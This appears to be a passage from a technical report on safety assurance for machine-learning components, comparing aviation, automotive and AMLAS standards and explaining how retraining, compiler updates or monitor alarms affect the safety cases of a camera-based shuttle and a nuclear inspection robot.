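These documents help little with the camera network itself. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing standards are insufficient because data drives the development of AI-based systems, rather than requirements as in conventional software.

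EASA is developing its own guidance to fill this gap. Its paper suggests that authorities ask how the applicant selected and labelled the data, whether the data is representative, and whether the tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases. It also suggests asking how the applicant will detect declining performance in service. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* found that formal proofs can support some of the agency's objectives for machine learning.

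None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and links them to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet responded to them in September, and it plans a second proposal to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its technical guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and operations without a human present. Comments on that draft closed on 12 August.

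The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, named ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when the two bodies aimed to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and example applications are due six months later.

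For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 calls for an argument that each AI element is acceptably safe, with evidence about its data, training, tests and behaviour in service. UL 4600, which covers autonomous products as a whole, requires a safety case and an independent assessment. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds that show whether a claim still holds in service. Both standards allow formal and statistical evidence, but the manufacturer must argue that the evidence is sufficient.

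Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York. It has six stages, from defining the component's role to putting it into service, and provides an argument template in GSN for each. The university's related guidance, *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, accepts both testing and static analysis, which examines a model without running it. It requires test data that the developers did not use for training. The university also asks for results with enough information for potential users to decide whether the model suits its purpose.

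| Document | Status in October 2026 | What it leaves open about the camera network |
|---|---|---|
| DO-333 and DO-330 | Published in 2011 and in use | How to judge training data, or a network whose requirement nobody can write as a formula |
| EASA's guidance | Second issue published in 2024, third issue and rules in draft | EASA's questions for authorities come without an acceptable error rate |
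| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Reinforcement learning, which a separate report is due to examine by mid-2027 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Which error rate is acceptable for a particular network |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | Which test method and pass mark to use |
| AMLAS | Published in 2021 | Whether the system-level safety requirements are right, since the method takes them as its starting point |

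Developers have used AMLAS for a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a learned component. Viger and colleagues point out that this work provides a complete example but does not measure the effectiveness or cost of the resulting safety case. The shuttle's certifier can use these documents to check that the maker has asked the right questions, but none of them determines whether 0.00105 is low enough.

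### What a change invalidates

Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and prone to error. It also found that analyses tend to overestimate the effects of a change, so engineers reopen more claims than necessary. Evidence records can narrow the search for affected claims. The maker looks up the changed item under "version", "assumptions" and "trusted base" in every record, and reopens the claims that depend on the records where it appears.

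| Change | What the maker has to renew | What remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the network | The camera tests and network proofs, and the argument that the injected faults resemble the camera's errors | The filter proof, the stopping proof and the brake tests |
| New operating conditions, such as work in the rain | The camera, scanner and brake tests for those conditions, and the site survey if the route changes | The filter proof, and the stopping proof wherever its assumptions still hold |
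| A compiler update | The link between the analysed code and the installed program, the timing measurements, and a comparison of the network's estimates before and after the update | The proof about the source code, the brake tests and the site survey |
| A monitor alarm | Nothing until someone finds the cause, then the claim whose assumption failed | Everything that does not depend on that assumption |

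The compiler is the easiest of these to overlook, because nobody has edited the filter or the network and the source files keep their hashes. But a new compiler may arrange the calculations differently, which can change the rounding and execution time. The maker can run both builds on the same stored images and check that their estimates differ by no more than 0.01 m. If the analysed source code is unchanged, the proof still holds, but its trusted base now includes the new compiler instead of the old one.

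Retraining the network affects the evidence for the monitor's miss rate, though the two may seem unrelated. The team measured that rate by injecting 59 faults that added several metres to the old network's estimates. If the new network tends to lose the obstacle for half a second, those tests are weak evidence of whether the monitor would catch the new errors.

An alarm does not necessarily contradict the safety case. The camera's limit of 0.001 allows about four over-readings a month, so two confirmed cases are no reason to withdraw the claim. The maker can set a threshold for reopening the claim in advance, as with UL 4600's indicators. Nine over-readings in one month would be a good threshold, because a network with a true rate of exactly 0.001 would produce nine or more in about 2 per cent of months. Even so, such a network would reach the threshold by chance in about one year out of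 four. The maker should investigate every over-reading, whatever the monthly total, because three on the same corner may have a common cause that the total does not show.

### Updating the nuclear robot's safety case

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework that keeps a safety case up to date during design, operation and later changes. So far they have built part of the design stage for the inspection robot.

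The automated part is a plug-in for PRISM. When an engineer saves the file of formal properties, the plug-in runs PRISM, extracts the results and regenerates the matching goals in the safety case, which prevents copying errors. As described, the plug-in reacts to changes in the property file, so an engineer who edits only the robot's model would still have to start the update manually.

Some results also need a limit before they can support a claim. For 11 of the 17 properties, PRISM calculates a number, such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone, but the property does not state an acceptable value. If a change to the model raised that probability from 1 to 20 per cent, the plug-in would insert the new figure but no property would fail, so a reviewer would have to notice the difference.

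Engineers still link the results of the second model checker, FDR4, to the safety case by hand. They also manually label the generated goals with the condition that a monitor should check or the effort needed to renew the evidence.

The stages after design are only a proposal. One monitor would detect when an assumption fails in operation and reopen the goal that depends on it. Another would track a confidence score for each goal and reopen the goal if its score fell below a threshold such as 0.95, though practitioners have raised doubts about such scores. After a change, the software would classify each goal as valid, invalid or uncertain. Engineers would then renew the evidence in an order based on its cost and its importance for safety.

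Abeywickrama and colleagues compare their framework with principles that the nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published jointly, which call for assurance throughout a system's life. The comparison is their own, and they have not yet extended the framework to learned components. That extension would be harder to automate. Software can rerun the proof of the shuttle's filter within minutes of an edit, but a retrained camera network needs another 2,995 approaches, or about three weeks of the yard's traffic.
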